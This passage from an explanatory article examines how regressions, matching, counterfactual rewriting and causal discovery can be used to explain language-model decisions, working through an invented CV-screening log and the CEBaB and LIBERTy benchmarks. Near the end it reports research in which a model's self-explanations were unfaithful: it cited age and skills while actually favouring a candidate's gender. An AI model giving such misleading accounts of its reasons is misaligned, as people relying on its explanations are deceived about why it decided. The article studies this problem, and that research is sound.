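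A balanced design can help even when nobody can assign the cause. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) studied whether models favour answers by other models from the same family, such as Qwen or Llama. Judges from four families compared every pairing of the four families' answers, producing 9,312 judgments. In a logistic regression, the coefficient for belonging to the same family was 0.270 on its own and 0.301 with controls for quality, length, style and other differences. By contrast, the degree's coefficient in our log fell from 1.51 to 0. One reason for the difference is that the four families' judges saw each family's answers equally often, so good answers weren't concentrated among those judged by their own family.

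We lose this balance if we look at one judge at a time. The Qwen judge supported Qwen's answers 16 percentage points more than other families' answers, but Qwen's answers were also the strongest. Compared with the other judges' treatment of the same answers, its extra support was 7.6 points. The Yi judge seemed to have no preference for Yi's answers, which were the weakest, but by the same comparison its extra support was also 7.6 points.

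Randomisation and factorial designs prevent confounding and ensure overlap, but they do not make a change well defined or a label accurate. The average effects they estimate also depend on the mix of inputs the investigator chose. The model in the earlier example shortlists applicants with probability 0.8 if they have a degree, experience or both, and 0.2 if they have neither. Adding a degree therefore raises the probability by 0.6 for applicants without experience and does not change it for the rest. The average effect is 0.3 in a balanced set of CVs, but it would be 0.06 if nine in ten applicants had experience.

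### Why use a log if the model is available?

Someone who can query the model can run one of these experiments, and Kireyev agrees that an experiment is better for learning the effect on users in general. There are still reasons to work from a log of past decisions.

One objection to editing inputs is that the results can be unnatural, as in the deletion tests, while a log contains only CVs that people sent. This objection is stronger against LIME, which deletes words at random, than against a factorial design, whose profiles can all be believable.

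Writing good edits usually costs more than running the model. For CEBaB, people rewrote 2,299 original reviews to change one concept at a time, producing a total of 15,089 texts, and five people checked the labels on each. In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, Wu, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022) say that few datasets have so many edits written by people. They suggest instead matching each text with a real one that differs in one label, which saves money but brings back the assumption about hidden confounders. Labelling a log can be much cheaper. Kireyev puts the cost of having a model label refusals at about 30 cents per 1,000 conversations.

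Some concepts also can't be changed alone. Making a CV sound more senior changes its vocabulary and probably its length. These features vary together in real CVs too, so a log helps only if it includes enough exceptions. The best reason to use a log may be that the model that made the decision is no longer available, since no experiment on a newer version can establish why the old one rejected somebody.

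If the same version of the model is still available, a small experiment can check the regression. The investigator randomly selects 100 CVs that list the degree, deletes the degree from each, and runs the model once on each edited CV. If interpreted causally, the regression on the degree alone predicts that the model will shortlist about 32 of them, while the regression that includes experience predicts about 68.

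## When does the regression give the wrong answer?

In our log, adding management experience to the regression changes the degree's coefficient from 1.51 to exactly 0, which is correct. But the log was unusually clean. Fairly small changes to it make the same regression give the wrong answer, and often the investigator can't tell this from the output.

### Experience recorded wrongly

Suppose somebody labels each CV for management experience and gets a random 20% wrong. The model responds to the experience each CV actually shows, but the investigator has only the labels.

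| Label | Degree | Applicants | Really experienced | Shortlisted | Share shortlisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | Yes | 340 | 320 | 260 | 76% |
| Experienced | No | 160 | 80 | 80 | 50% |
| Not experienced | Yes | 160 | 80 | 80 | 50% |
| Not experienced | No | 340 | 20 | 80 | 24% |

Among applicants labelled as experienced, the odds of being shortlisted are 260/80 = 3.25 with the degree and 80/80 = 1 without it, so the odds ratio is 3.25. The ratio is the same among the other applicants. The regression therefore gives the degree a coefficient of 1.18, although the true value is 0. The experience label also gets 1.18, so the two features look equally important even though the model ignores the degree.

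Controlling for the label doesn't work because having the degree helps predict whether an applicant's label is wrong. Among applicants labelled as experienced, 94% of those with the degree are actually experienced, compared with only 50% of those without it. So comparing applicants with the same label still partly compares experienced people with inexperienced ones. Even if only 5% of the labels were wrong, the odds ratio would still be 1.67. With a larger log, the investigator would only become more confident in that estimate.

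An investigator can correct for the labelling errors by rereading a sample of CVs to find the error rate. If *n* of the 500 applicants with the degree are experienced, then 0.8*n* + 0.2(500 − *n*) of them should be labelled as experienced. In the log, 340 are, so *n* is 400. The same calculation for shortlisted applicants gives 320, so the model shortlisted 80% of experienced applicants with the degree, the same share as for those without it. But this correction works only if the error rates are the same for everyone. A language model that labels CVs might wrongly label applicants as experienced more often if they went to a famous business school.

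### Confounder or mediator?

So far we have treated experience as a confounder, which is right if able managers go on to take business degrees. But people may also get management jobs because they went to business school, which would make experience a mediator. In that case, if nothing else influences both the degree and the experience, going to business school raises the share with experience from 20% to 80% in the thousand records. It therefore raises the chance of being shortlisted from 0.32 to 0.68, or by 36 percentage points, even though editing the degree line on a finished CV still has no effect on that chance.

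The investigator can't tell from the table which account is right, because both would produce the same numbers. In both, the degree and the decision are unrelated among people with the same experience. The dates on the CVs might help, since a job that ended before the degree began can't have resulted from it.

Controlling for experience is correct under both accounts if the question is about the text of the CV, but only under the first if the question is about going to business school. In *Model-agnostic explanations and their limitations*, a set of slides, Loftus, Bynum and colleagues propose plots that show both answers. One curve shows how the predictor's output changes when one input changes and the others are held fixed. The other shows how it changes when the other inputs also respond, according to a causal model of how the inputs affect each other. They note that popular explanation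 tools usually show only direct effects, so these tools can miss indirect discrimination, where a model doesn't take race as an input but uses something that depends on it. Someone has to supply the causal model, and they acknowledge that a bad one can lead to a bad explanation.

### Missing records

Suppose the firm kept all the CVs that the model shortlisted and all the rejected ones with a business degree, in case it had a vacancy later, but deleted three-quarters of the other rejected CVs.

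| CV shows | Shortlisted | Rejected and still on file | Share shortlisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| E and B | 320 | 80 | 80% |
| E only | 80 | 5 | 94% |
| B only | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Neither | 80 | 80 | 50% |

The degree now has an odds ratio of 0.25 at both levels of experience, so its coefficient is −1.39, and a model that ignores the degree appears to penalize it. Whether a CV is on file is a collider, because the degree and the decision both affect it, and the investigator has unintentionally selected cases by its value. Experience keeps its correct coefficient of 2.77. An investigator who doesn't know the deletion rule has no sign of the error, but one who does can correct it by giving a weight of four to each of the 85 surviving rejections of applicants without a degree.

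Selection can also mislead people about the world even when an explanation is right about the model. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, simulated 20,000 hospital patients and trained a model to predict kidney disease. In their simulation, age raises the risk of the disease, and age and the disease each make a hospital stay more likely. Among people in hospital, older people were therefore less likely to have the disease, and the model predicted a lower risk for them. An explanation that shows this is faithful to the model, but a reader who concluded that ageing protects the kidneys would be wrong.

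### Too few exceptions

The regression's evidence about the degree comes from the 200 applicants who have one qualification without the other. If there were only 20, ten of each kind, in a log of the same size, the estimate for the degree would still be 0, but the 95% interval would run from −1.11 to 1.11. The investigator then couldn't rule out that the degree triples the odds of being shortlisted or cuts them to a third.

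A wide interval is at least a warning. The regression gives none if one kind of applicant is missing and the formula fills the gap. Take the earlier model that shortlists with probability 0.8 if a CV shows at least one qualification and 0.2 if it shows neither. Suppose its log contains 400 applicants with both, 100 with only experience, 500 with neither, and nobody with only the degree. The regression fits all three groups perfectly with

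log-odds = −1.39 + 2.77E + 0B

For an applicant with the degree but no experience, the regression predicts a probability of 0.2, but the model would give her 0.8. The degree makes no difference for applicants with experience, and the regression wrongly extends this to applicants without it.

Some fitting methods make the problem worse by favouring simple models. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues demonstrate this in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, using 10,000 simulated customers whose subscriptions are up for renewal. Advertising has no effect on renewal in their simulation, but the company advertises more to customers who use the product a lot or have had a recent upgrade, and both of these raise renewal. The fitted model gave advertising a positive effect because advertising spend summarises usage and upgrades, which lets the model predict renewal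 with one input instead of two. A surrogate fitted by a similar method could also give weight to an input that has no effect on a screening model's decisions.

Dillon and colleagues corrected the error with a method called double machine learning. They separately predicted advertising and renewal from the possible causes of advertising, then looked for a relationship between the variation left unexplained in each. They found no evidence of one. The method needs some unexplained variation to work with, so it can't help with a log in which everyone has both qualifications or neither.

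### The Table 2 fallacy

Medical papers often describe the patients in Table 1 and list an adjusted result for every variable in Table 2. In *The Table 2 Fallacy*, Westreich and Greenland (2013) warn against interpreting every result in Table 2 as the same kind of effect.

They imagine a regression that estimates how HIV infection affects the risk of stroke, controlling for smoking and age. In their causal graph, age affects smoking, both affect the chance of infection, and all three affect the risk of stroke. The coefficient for HIV then measures its total effect. The coefficient for smoking leaves out any strokes that smoking causes by making infection more likely, because the regression compares people with the same HIV status. The coefficient for age leaves out the effects of age through both infection and smoking, because the regression holds both fixed.

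The same thing happens in our regression if business school leads to management jobs. The coefficient of 2.77 measures the whole effect of experience, but the coefficient of 0 measures only the effect of listing the degree on the CV. A careers adviser who used the coefficients to rank the two would tell students that business school makes no difference, when it raises their chances by 36 percentage points.

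A regression can also get one coefficient right and others wrong. Westreich and Greenland add a hidden factor that affects both smoking and stroke. The coefficient for HIV is still correct, because the hidden factor is related to HIV only through smoking, which the regression controls for. The coefficients for smoking and age are confounded. Age is affected because smoking is a collider between age and the hidden factor, so the two become related among people who smoke the same amount.

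The thousand CVs can hide a similar error. Suppose the model pays no attention to management experience and looks for management jargon instead. Of the CVs that show experience, 90% contain the jargon, compared with 10% of the rest, and the degree makes no difference to this. The model shortlists with probability 0.875 if it finds the jargon and 0.125 if it doesn't. The share of experienced applicants it shortlists is

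0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.8

For everyone else it is 0.2, so the log looks the same as before. The regression still correctly gives the degree a coefficient of 0, but it gives experience 2.77, which is wrong because adding experience to a CV in plain words would change nothing.

*Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* points out that a regression applies the same controls to every variable in it. Controls that suit one variable may not suit another, so investigators can fit a separate regression for each question, with controls chosen to suit it. The S-Learner estimates the effects of several concepts by switching labels in one regression, so the assumption of no hidden confounders must hold for each concept. Confusing direct and total effects is less of a problem there, because someone explaining a text model usually wants the direct effect of changing the text.

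In *Table 2 Fallacy*, Tennant makes the stronger claim that nobody can interpret a predictive model built only from data, however transparent it is. He discusses a transparent model of deaths from COVID-19 with more than 20 risk factors. He is right that its coefficients don't reveal what causes the deaths, but they do show how the model would score a different patient.

### When the formula has the wrong shape

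Suppose a model uses both an applicant's degree and their experience. Half the applicants have experience, and the degree is equally common among those with and without it, so experience can't confound the effect of the degree.

| Applicants | Shortlisted without the degree | Shortlisted with the degree | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without experience | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 9 |
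| With experience | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 9 |
| All | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 5.4 |

The odds ratio is 9 in both groups but 5.4 for everyone together. Statisticians call it noncollapsible for this reason. *Making apples from oranges* explains that this happens even in a perfect randomised trial, however large, whenever the added variable helps to predict the outcome. The difference in probabilities doesn't have this problem, since it is 0.4 in both groups and for everyone together. Pearce (2026) notes in *Collapsibility in case-control studies* that the ratio of two probabilities doesn't have it either.

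Both odds ratios are correct. The 9 compares applicants with the same experience, and the 5.4 compares the whole pool with and without the degree. But using a change in the coefficient as a test for confounding can mislead. Adding experience moves the degree's coefficient from 1.69 to 2.20 here, and an investigator might wrongly conclude that experience had been hiding part of the effect. Converting the results to probabilities, as the adjustment formula does, avoids this mistake.

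The regression fails more seriously when the effect of one input depends on another. Suppose a model shortlists with probability 0.8 if a CV shows exactly one of the two qualifications and 0.2 otherwise, and the investigator has 250 CVs with each combination of the two. The model shortlists half of the applicants with experience and half of those without it, and the same is true of the degree. Both coefficients are therefore 0, and the regression predicts 0.5 for everybody.

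As averages, the zeros are correct. Adding the degree raises the probability by 0.6 for people without experience and lowers it by 0.6 for people with experience, which cancels out. As an explanation, they would be useless to any applicant. As before, a third input for having both qualifications solves the problem:

log-odds = −1.39 + 2.77E + 2.77B − 5.55(E × B)

The investigator has to think of adding it, however. With ten yes-or-no inputs there are 45 such pairs, as well as every larger combination.

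The evidence on how often people decide this way is mixed. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, studied a psychologist who rated people's sociability from eight personality scores. The psychologist said that some scores mattered only in pairs, when both were very high or very low. Hoffman built a model that included those pairs, and its predictions correlated at 0.88 with the psychologist's ratings, but a plain weighted sum reached 0.91. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are. But *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment*, a later reanalysis of other clinicians' judgments, attributes earlier failures to find such patterns to a lack of good nonlinear models. A formula that included how spread out a patient's scores were fitted better than a weighted sum. Failing to find a combination is therefore weak evidence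 that there isn't one, especially for a neural network, which can combine its inputs in many more ways than anyone will try.

### Good predictions from wrong weights

Hoffman's main argument was that a regression can predict decisions well without having roughly the right coefficients. He fitted weighted sums to the ratings of people who judged the intelligence of 100 others from nine pieces of information, and for one judge the correlation between prediction and rating was 0.948. He warned that even perfect prediction would not show that he had discovered the judge's mental process. He called such a model "paramorphic", a word he took from mineralogy. A chemist who reported only that calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate would be correct but would miss the difference in their crystals.

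Hoffman also asked judges to divide 100 points among the pieces of information according to how much they had used each one. The formula predicted one judge's ratings almost perfectly and a second judge's less well (0.829), but the first judge's points differed more from the formula's weights. Neither this difference nor the accuracy of the predictions shows whether the judge or the formula was wrong.

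In one of his numerical examples, a judge's ratings have a correlation of 0.4 with one cue and 0 with another, and the two cues have a correlation of 0.707 with each other. The best weights are 0.8 for the first cue and −0.566 for the second, even if the judge never saw the second cue. This could happen if the judge saw only the verbal half of a test, while the investigator recorded the total score and the arithmetic half. The regression subtracts the arithmetic score from the total to recover the verbal score. Adding the unseen cue raises the correlation between the predictions and the ratings from 0.4 to 0.566.

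Hoffman proposed solving this by multiplying each weight by the cue's own correlation with the judgment, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. The unseen cue then gets 0. But this doesn't always work. In our log with mislabelled experience, the degree would still get half the total weight.

Wrong weights often predict nearly as well as the right ones. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (Dawes, 1979) describes predictions of how faculty would later rate graduate students. An equally weighted sum of test scores, college grades and the selectivity of the college had a correlation of 0.48 with the ratings, compared with 0.19 for the admissions committee's judgments. Equal weights also did better than weights fitted to half the students and tested on the others. In our original log, a score based on experience alone has a correlation of 0.60 with the decisions.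 Giving equal weight to the irrelevant degree lowers this only to 0.54.

*Man vs Model of Man* reports that linear models fitted to clinicians' judgments were generally more accurate than the clinicians themselves on a diagnostic task. A surrogate that gets more cases right than the clinician it imitates must disagree with that clinician about some patients, so its higher accuracy is partly evidence that it isn't a faithful copy.

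### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

Sensitivity analysis accepts that something may be missing and asks how much it would have to matter. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, start with a formula for the most that a hidden confounder could inflate a ratio of two probabilities. Let *r* be the factor by which the confounder can multiply the chance of the outcome. Let *s* be the factor by which it is more common in one group than in the other. The largest possible inflation is then

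*rs* / (*r* + *s* − 1)

They apply it to a study in which babies fed only on formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as babies fed only on breast milk. The study hadn't controlled for smoking. If smoking made such deaths up to four times as likely, and was twice as common among mothers in the formula group, it could have inflated the result by a factor of at most 8/5 = 1.6. After adjusting for smoking, the ratio would still be at least 3.9/1.6, or about 2.4.

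Few investigators know *r* and *s*, so VanderWeele and Ding set them equal and solve for the smallest value that could explain away the whole result. They call this the E-value. For an observed ratio *R* above 1,

E-value = *R* + √(*R* × (*R* − 1))

The E-value for the breastfeeding study is 7.2, and few hidden confounders are that strong. In our log, the model shortlisted 68% of applicants with the degree and 32% of those without it, a ratio of 2.125, so the E-value is 2.125 + √(2.125 × 1.125) = 3.67. Management experience multiplies the chance of being shortlisted by 4 and is four times as common among people with the degree, so it could inflate the ratio by up to 16/7 = 2.29, enough to explain away the whole association. An investigator who hadn't recorded experience couldn't know this, but would know how strong a confounder to look for.

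The formula is easy to misuse with a logistic regression, which gives odds ratios. Putting our odds ratio of 4.5 directly into it gives an E-value of 8.5, and the investigator would wrongly conclude that a confounder with ratios of 4 was far too weak. When an outcome is common, *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* recommends taking the square root of the odds ratio first. In our log that gives 2.125, which happens to equal the risk ratio exactly.

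An E-value also means little until somebody compares it with real candidates for the hidden confounder. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* asks researchers to say what the confounder might be, and to compare the E-value with the strength of the variables they did measure. VanderWeele and Ding add that measurement error and selection need separate attention. In the mislabelled log, which is an example of measurement error, the ratio for the degree is 1.72 after controlling for the label, and the E-value is 2.83. The experience that the labels missed accounts for the entire result, but an investigator who thought experience was already controlled for might conclude that no other confounder could be that strong.

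### Letting software look for the causal graph

Investigators use sensitivity analysis to assess how wrong their causal graph could be, and causal discovery to try to learn the graph from the data. In *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) apply causal discovery to image classifiers, using only labels for each image and the classifier's outputs. The algorithm they use, FCI, allows for unrecorded confounders.

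FCI starts with a link between every pair of variables. It deletes a link if the two variables are unrelated, or become unrelated among cases that match on other variables. It then works out what it can about the direction of the remaining links. A feature linked to the classifier's output may be a cause of the output or share a hidden cause with it, or the data may not settle whether the feature is a cause.

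On our original log, FCI would delete the link between the degree and the decision, because the two are unrelated among people with the same experience. The log can't show whether the model responds to experience or to jargon, so FCI would mark experience as only a possible cause. It would also leave open whether the degree leads to the experience or the other way round, which the log can't show either.

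Sani and colleagues tested the method on simulated pictures of bars, circles and triangles. They built a classifier that used only vertical and horizontal bars, then left the horizontal bars out of the labels. Horizontal bars made triangles more likely, so triangles were associated with the classifier's output, and a method that ignored hidden confounders would have rated them as important. FCI correctly identified a hidden cause shared by triangles and the output. The evidence came from circles, which also made triangles more likely. If triangles had affected the output, circles should have been associated with it too, but they were not.

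This reasoning assumes that separate influences never cancel out exactly. Statisticians call this assumption "faithfulness", which is unrelated to the faithfulness of explanations. The model that requires exactly one of the two qualifications violates this assumption. In balanced data, neither qualification by itself is associated with the decision, so FCI would delete both links, as if neither qualification mattered.

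When the data can't rule out hidden confounders, such analyses give vague answers. On the mislabelled log, FCI would keep both links and mark experience and the degree as possible causes. This is better than the regression's definite 1.18, but it doesn't tell an applicant much. Sani and colleagues acknowledge that these analyses may support only negative conclusions unless the investigator can add outside knowledge.

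Sani and colleagues also tried the method on real images. For a classifier that sorted birds into nine groups, they had to merge 312 yes-or-no labels into 26 broader ones, because many combinations of the original labels rarely or never occurred. Wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape came out most consistently as causes or possible causes. For a classifier that looked for pneumonia in X-rays, the findings that stood out were collapsed lung tissue, fluid around the lung, and a hazy patch called an infiltrate. The researchers call this reassuring because doctors associate all three with pneumonia.

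That makes the explanation plausible, but a classifier can rely on things that no doctor would. Sani and colleagues describe a study in which researchers compared a skin cancer classifier's results on the same photographs with and without violet markings. The markings strongly affected whether the classifier called a lesion cancerous.

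## How do explanations score when they are checked against experiments on the model?

We could see each failure in the altered logs because we knew the screening rule. Nobody knows the rule inside a real language model, so researchers have to grade an explanation by experiment. They change one concept in a text, run the model on both versions, and compare the change in its output with the change the explanation predicted.

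### Measuring the error

The causal concept effect is an average over many texts. For a single text, Abraham and colleagues define an individual causal concept effect, which in simplified form is

individual effect = *f*(text with the concept changed) − *f*(original text)

The changed text is the one that the same situation would have produced if that concept alone had been different. Since *f* gives a probability for each possible answer, the effect is a list of changes in probability, one per answer. If adding management experience to a CV raises the probability of "shortlist" from 0.2 to 0.8, the probability of "reject" falls by the same amount, and the effect is (0.6, −0.6).

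An explanation method has to predict this list without access to the edited text. Its error is the distance between the predicted effect and the true one, averaged over many edits. Abraham and colleagues measure distance in three ways. Euclidean distance reflects any difference between the two effects. Cosine distance compares only their directions, and runs from 0 (the same direction) through 1 (unrelated) to 2 (opposite). The third measure compares only their sizes.

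| Predicted effect, when the true one is (0.6, −0.6) | Euclidean | Cosine | Size only |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, −0.3) | 0.42 | 0 | 0.42 |
| (−0.6, 0.6) | 1.70 | 2 | 0 |

An explanation that gets the effect exactly backwards has a perfect score on size, so no single column is enough.

### How well does the regression do?

CEBaB's edited restaurant reviews make this comparison possible. The majority label matched the editor's goal for 99% of the edits, but the edits are still a slightly noisy standard for checking explanations. In 176 cases, two people made the same change to the same review, and the two versions didn't always get the same rating, though most pairs were within one star of each other.

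Abraham and colleagues tested several methods, including the S-Learner, which switches one label in a regression, and a deliberately simple baseline. To estimate how better service would change the model's output for a review, the baseline picks a real review at random from those with the same labels for food, ambience and noise but a positive label for service, and takes the difference between the model's outputs for the two. These are the errors (lower is better) for BERT, an early language model that they trained to predict ratings of one to five stars.

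| Method | How it estimates the effect | Euclidean | Cosine | Size only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-Learner | Regression on all four labels | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| INLP | Removes the concept from the model's activations | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Sampling | Finds a real review with the target labels | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| CONEXP | Compares average outputs with and without the concept | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
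| TCAV | Measures sensitivity to a direction in the activations | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| CausaLM | Retrains the model so that it can't detect the concept | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Random guess | – | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| ConceptSHAP | Divides credit among concepts with Shapley values | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |

Abraham and colleagues found it striking that the sampling baseline beat almost every dedicated method. Only INLP and the S-Learner matched or beat it on any measure. On the five-star task, the S-Learner had the lowest Euclidean error for all four models explained. But when the models only had to separate good reviews from bad, the baseline was clearly better, with an error of 0.19 for BERT against the S-Learner's 0.31.

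CONEXP is the plain comparison that gave the business degree an effect of 0.36 in our log. Controlling for the other concepts therefore lowered the Euclidean error only slightly, from 0.82 to 0.74. An error of 0.74 is not very good. A method that always predicted no effect would have an error equal to the average size of the true effects, which is probably about 0.8 for BERT, judging by the scores of TCAV, whose predicted directions were no better than chance.

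One reason is that reviews with the same labels all get the same estimate. This estimate is close to an average, so it is rarely far wrong but usually too small. A randomly sampled review gives effects of a realistic size, but it also differs from the original in length, style and other unlabelled features.

The comparison was also uneven. The S-Learner and the sampling method used both the direction of the change and predicted labels for the other concepts, while TCAV, ConceptSHAP and CausaLM had neither. INLP and CausaLM can only estimate the effect of removing a concept, so they could not properly predict what happens when bad service becomes good.

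### Rewriting the review

Gat and colleagues asked ChatGPT to edit a review by changing one concept and keeping the confounders fixed, then ran the model they were explaining on the edited review. They tested this method on CEBaB with five models, including two versions of Llama 2, and averaged the three kinds of error over 24 changes.

| Source of the comparison text | Average error, one text | Average error, ten texts |
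|---|---|---|
| T5, a small model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT, shown three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT, shown none | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Best matching method | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Sampling method from CEBaB | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random review with the new value of the concept | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Rewriting a diner's review worked much better than using a different person's review, because a rewrite keeps the diner's other opinions and phrasing. T5 had a further advantage because it was trained on edits written for the same benchmark, so it had already learned the style of the edits it was scored against.

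Averaging over ten texts helped every method, since some of the accidental differences cancel out. Averaging over more matches helps only up to a point, because each extra match is less similar to the original. The quality of a match also depends on the available candidates. When Gat and colleagues added the human edits to the pool, the error of their best matching method fell from 0.52 to 0.09.

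Matching still has practical advantages. It can be up to 1,000 times faster than having a language model write new texts, and it can work from a log, while rewriting requires access to the model.

### Texts with a known causal graph

Toker and colleagues wanted reference answers that didn't depend on human editors, so for LIBERTy they wrote equations for three small invented scenarios and had GPT-4o turn the results into text. In one dataset, a nurse talks to a personnel officer, and the model being explained predicts whether the nurse will experience violence at work. In another, a patient describes symptoms on a forum, and the model chooses between migraine, sinusitis and influenza. In the third, an applicant writes a personal statement for a CV, and the model grades the applicant's quality.

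One of the nurse equations shows how they generate a counterfactual. Age has the value 0, 1 or 2, for three age bands, and so does length of service:

service = 0.8 × age + noise, rounded to 0, 1 or 2

Suppose a nurse in the middle age band has a noise value of 0.1. Her service score is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, which rounds to 1, meaning 10 to 19 years of service. To see what would have happened if she were in the oldest band, Toker and colleagues set age to 2 and keep the noise at 0.1. The score becomes 1.7, which rounds to 2, meaning 20 to 25 years. GPT-4o then writes a new interview from the updated values, using the same outline and invented background details.

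They tested explanations of five models. They had trained three fairly small ones on the task (DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen 2.5) and gave the other two, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, only instructions. Besides the error, they measured order-faithfulness. For each text, they took two possible changes and checked, for each possible answer, whether the explanation correctly identified which change raised that answer's probability more. Guessing would be right about half the time.

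| Method | Error (lower is better) | Order-faithfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, using a model trained on the same task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted probabilities of each concept | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on predicted concepts | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching, using a general sentence model | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching, using a language model without task training | 0.51 | 0.64 |
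| Counterfactuals written by Gemini | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Linear erasure (LEACE) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Erasure removes whatever a linear formula could use to detect a concept in the activations. Its figures cover only the disease data and the three trained models, so they aren't comparable with the rest of the table. On those cases, generated counterfactuals had an order-faithfulness of about 0.47, nearly the same as erasure, while the best of the matching methods averaged 0.79.

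The ranking from CEBaB had reversed. Generated counterfactuals, the clear winner there, now did little better than chance, and the best method was a kind of matching that had done no better than random matching when Gat and colleagues tried it. On the disease data, generated counterfactuals scored only 0.10 for Llama 3.1, far below chance. Either they put almost everything in reverse order, or many comparisons were ties that counted as mistakes. This score doesn't explain the reversal, though, because leaving Llama out raises their overall average only to 0.54.

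### Why did the ranking reverse?

Toker and colleagues blame the older benchmark, which used human edits as the correct answers. When asked to change one thing in a short review, people and language models both make a small edit, so a language model scores well on such a benchmark by editing as people do. They conclude that the benchmark doesn't assess causal effects at all. This conclusion is too strong, because a human edit is still an intervention on the text, and running a model on both versions shows how it responds to that edit.

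A better explanation is that the benchmarks measure different effects. CEBaB's editors changed one aspect of a meal and kept the others fixed. In LIBERTy, changing the nurse's age also changes her length of service, and the model responds to both. With a CV, CEBaB's method would add a degree and leave the rest alone, while LIBERTy's would also change whatever depends on having gone to business school. An explanation could describe the model's response to every line of a CV perfectly and still lose marks in LIBERTy because it leaves out how one line depends on another in the invented world.

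Gemini had no way to learn those equations. A test of four prompts on the CV data fits this account fairly well. Order-faithfulness was lowest, at 0.49, when the prompt told Gemini to leave everything else unchanged, and highest, at 0.58, when it said that related concepts might need adjusting. (Toker and colleagues describe a different prompt as the best and used it for their main results. In their own figures it scored 0.54.)

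The experiment's design made matching easier. The candidate matches came from the same equations as the answer key, and GPT-4o wrote the texts for both. Every concept that affects the outcome is labeled. The outlines and background details are drawn at random, so they add noise without acting as hidden confounders. The texts also state their concepts much more openly than real ones do. One sample statement gives the applicant's age, race and sex, and adds that her high socioeconomic status has paid for her professional development. In a real log, a matching method would have to handle correlations, such as business graduates writing better prose, and gaps, such as applicants never mentioning their age. Hiding one of the concepts from the explanation methods and repeating the comparison would show how much the results depend on having every concept labeled.

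The winning method also had an advantage in explaining one of the models, a DeBERTa trained to predict the outcome, because it measures similarity with a version of DeBERTa trained for the same task. Its order-faithfulness was 0.88 for that model, 0.75 for Qwen and 0.70 for GPT-4o. A method that matches on predicted concepts reached 0.68 for GPT-4o.

In the case closest to ours, GPT-4o screening CVs, the result is unclear. Generated counterfactuals had the lowest error of any method, 0.43 against 0.50 for the overall winner, but slightly worse order-faithfulness for individual applicants (0.60 against 0.65). Toker and colleagues also ranked the eight concepts by their average importance to GPT-4o. The overall winner ordered 18 of the 28 pairs of concepts correctly, the fewest of the six methods tested. Generated counterfactuals ordered 21 correctly, and three other matching methods ordered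 22. The true top three concepts were work experience, education and race. The overall winner listed age instead of race, which would be a serious mistake in an audit for discrimination.

The answer key for CVs is also less reliable than the others. People who checked the texts found 84.7% of the intended concepts in the CV statements, compared with 97.9% in the nurse interviews and all of them in the disease posts. In one published pair, only the second statement should mention volunteering, but the first already describes volunteering at a care facility.

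None of the eight methods in LIBERTy is a regression on labels, so CEBaB remains the more direct test of the S-Learner. *Causal Proxy Models*, by Wu and colleagues, builds on the S-Learner by training a second neural network to imitate how the model being explained responds when a concept changes. Gat and colleagues call this method effective but note that it needs a new explainer for every model.

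### How much does gender matter to the model?

The same experiments can measure a model's sensitivity to a concept without any explanation method. Toker and colleagues add up the absolute changes in the probabilities of all the answers. When they changed an applicant's gender, GPT-4o's total was 0.21, compared with 0.43 for DeBERTa and 0.37 for the true outcome in the invented world. When they changed the applicant's work experience, GPT-4o's total was 0.73. They suggest that training to reduce bias has made GPT-4o less sensitive to demographic facts.

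The nurse interviews don't fit that account so well. GPT-4o's sensitivity to race was 0.72 there, the highest of the five models. But race affects which department a nurse works in, and GPT-4o is very sensitive to department (1.20). It may have responded to the move from family practice to the emergency ward and ignored race itself. Changing the race while keeping the department fixed would test this. The low figure for gender is also uncertain, because GPT-4o rewrites the whole statement each time and some of the change may be a response to the new wording, as it probably was when Yang and colleagues swapped the gender in medical questions.

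### Asking the model for its reasons

A language model can also explain its own answers, and chatbot users see this kind of explanation most often. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) tested such explanations against experiments. They had a second language model identify the concepts in a question and rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. For each concept, they estimated how far the change moved the distribution of the tested model's answers and how often that model's explanations implied that the concept had influenced its answer. They measured faithfulness as the correlation between these two estimates across concepts.

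Suppose our screening model also explained its decisions in words. Changing the experience on a CV affects its answers a lot, while changing the degree or the volunteering has no effect. The score is the correlation between how much each factor affects the answers and how often the explanations cite it. If the explanations cite experience 90% of the time and the other two factors 10% of the time each, the correlation is 1. If they cite the degree 90% of the time, experience 50% and volunteering 10%, the correlation is 0, even though half of the explanations mention the real reason.

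Estimating an effect for every concept in every question takes many runs, and each estimate is noisy. Matton and colleagues therefore used a Bayesian hierarchical model, which pools information across similar concepts in different questions. In one example, a language model choosing between two candidates for a nursing job favoured the woman, even when the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, but its explanations cited factors such as age and skills. On medical questions, the researchers found that some explanations were misleading about which evidence had affected the answer.

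The rewritten questions are approximate counterfactuals, so the estimates will be biased if the second model tends to change more than the concept.

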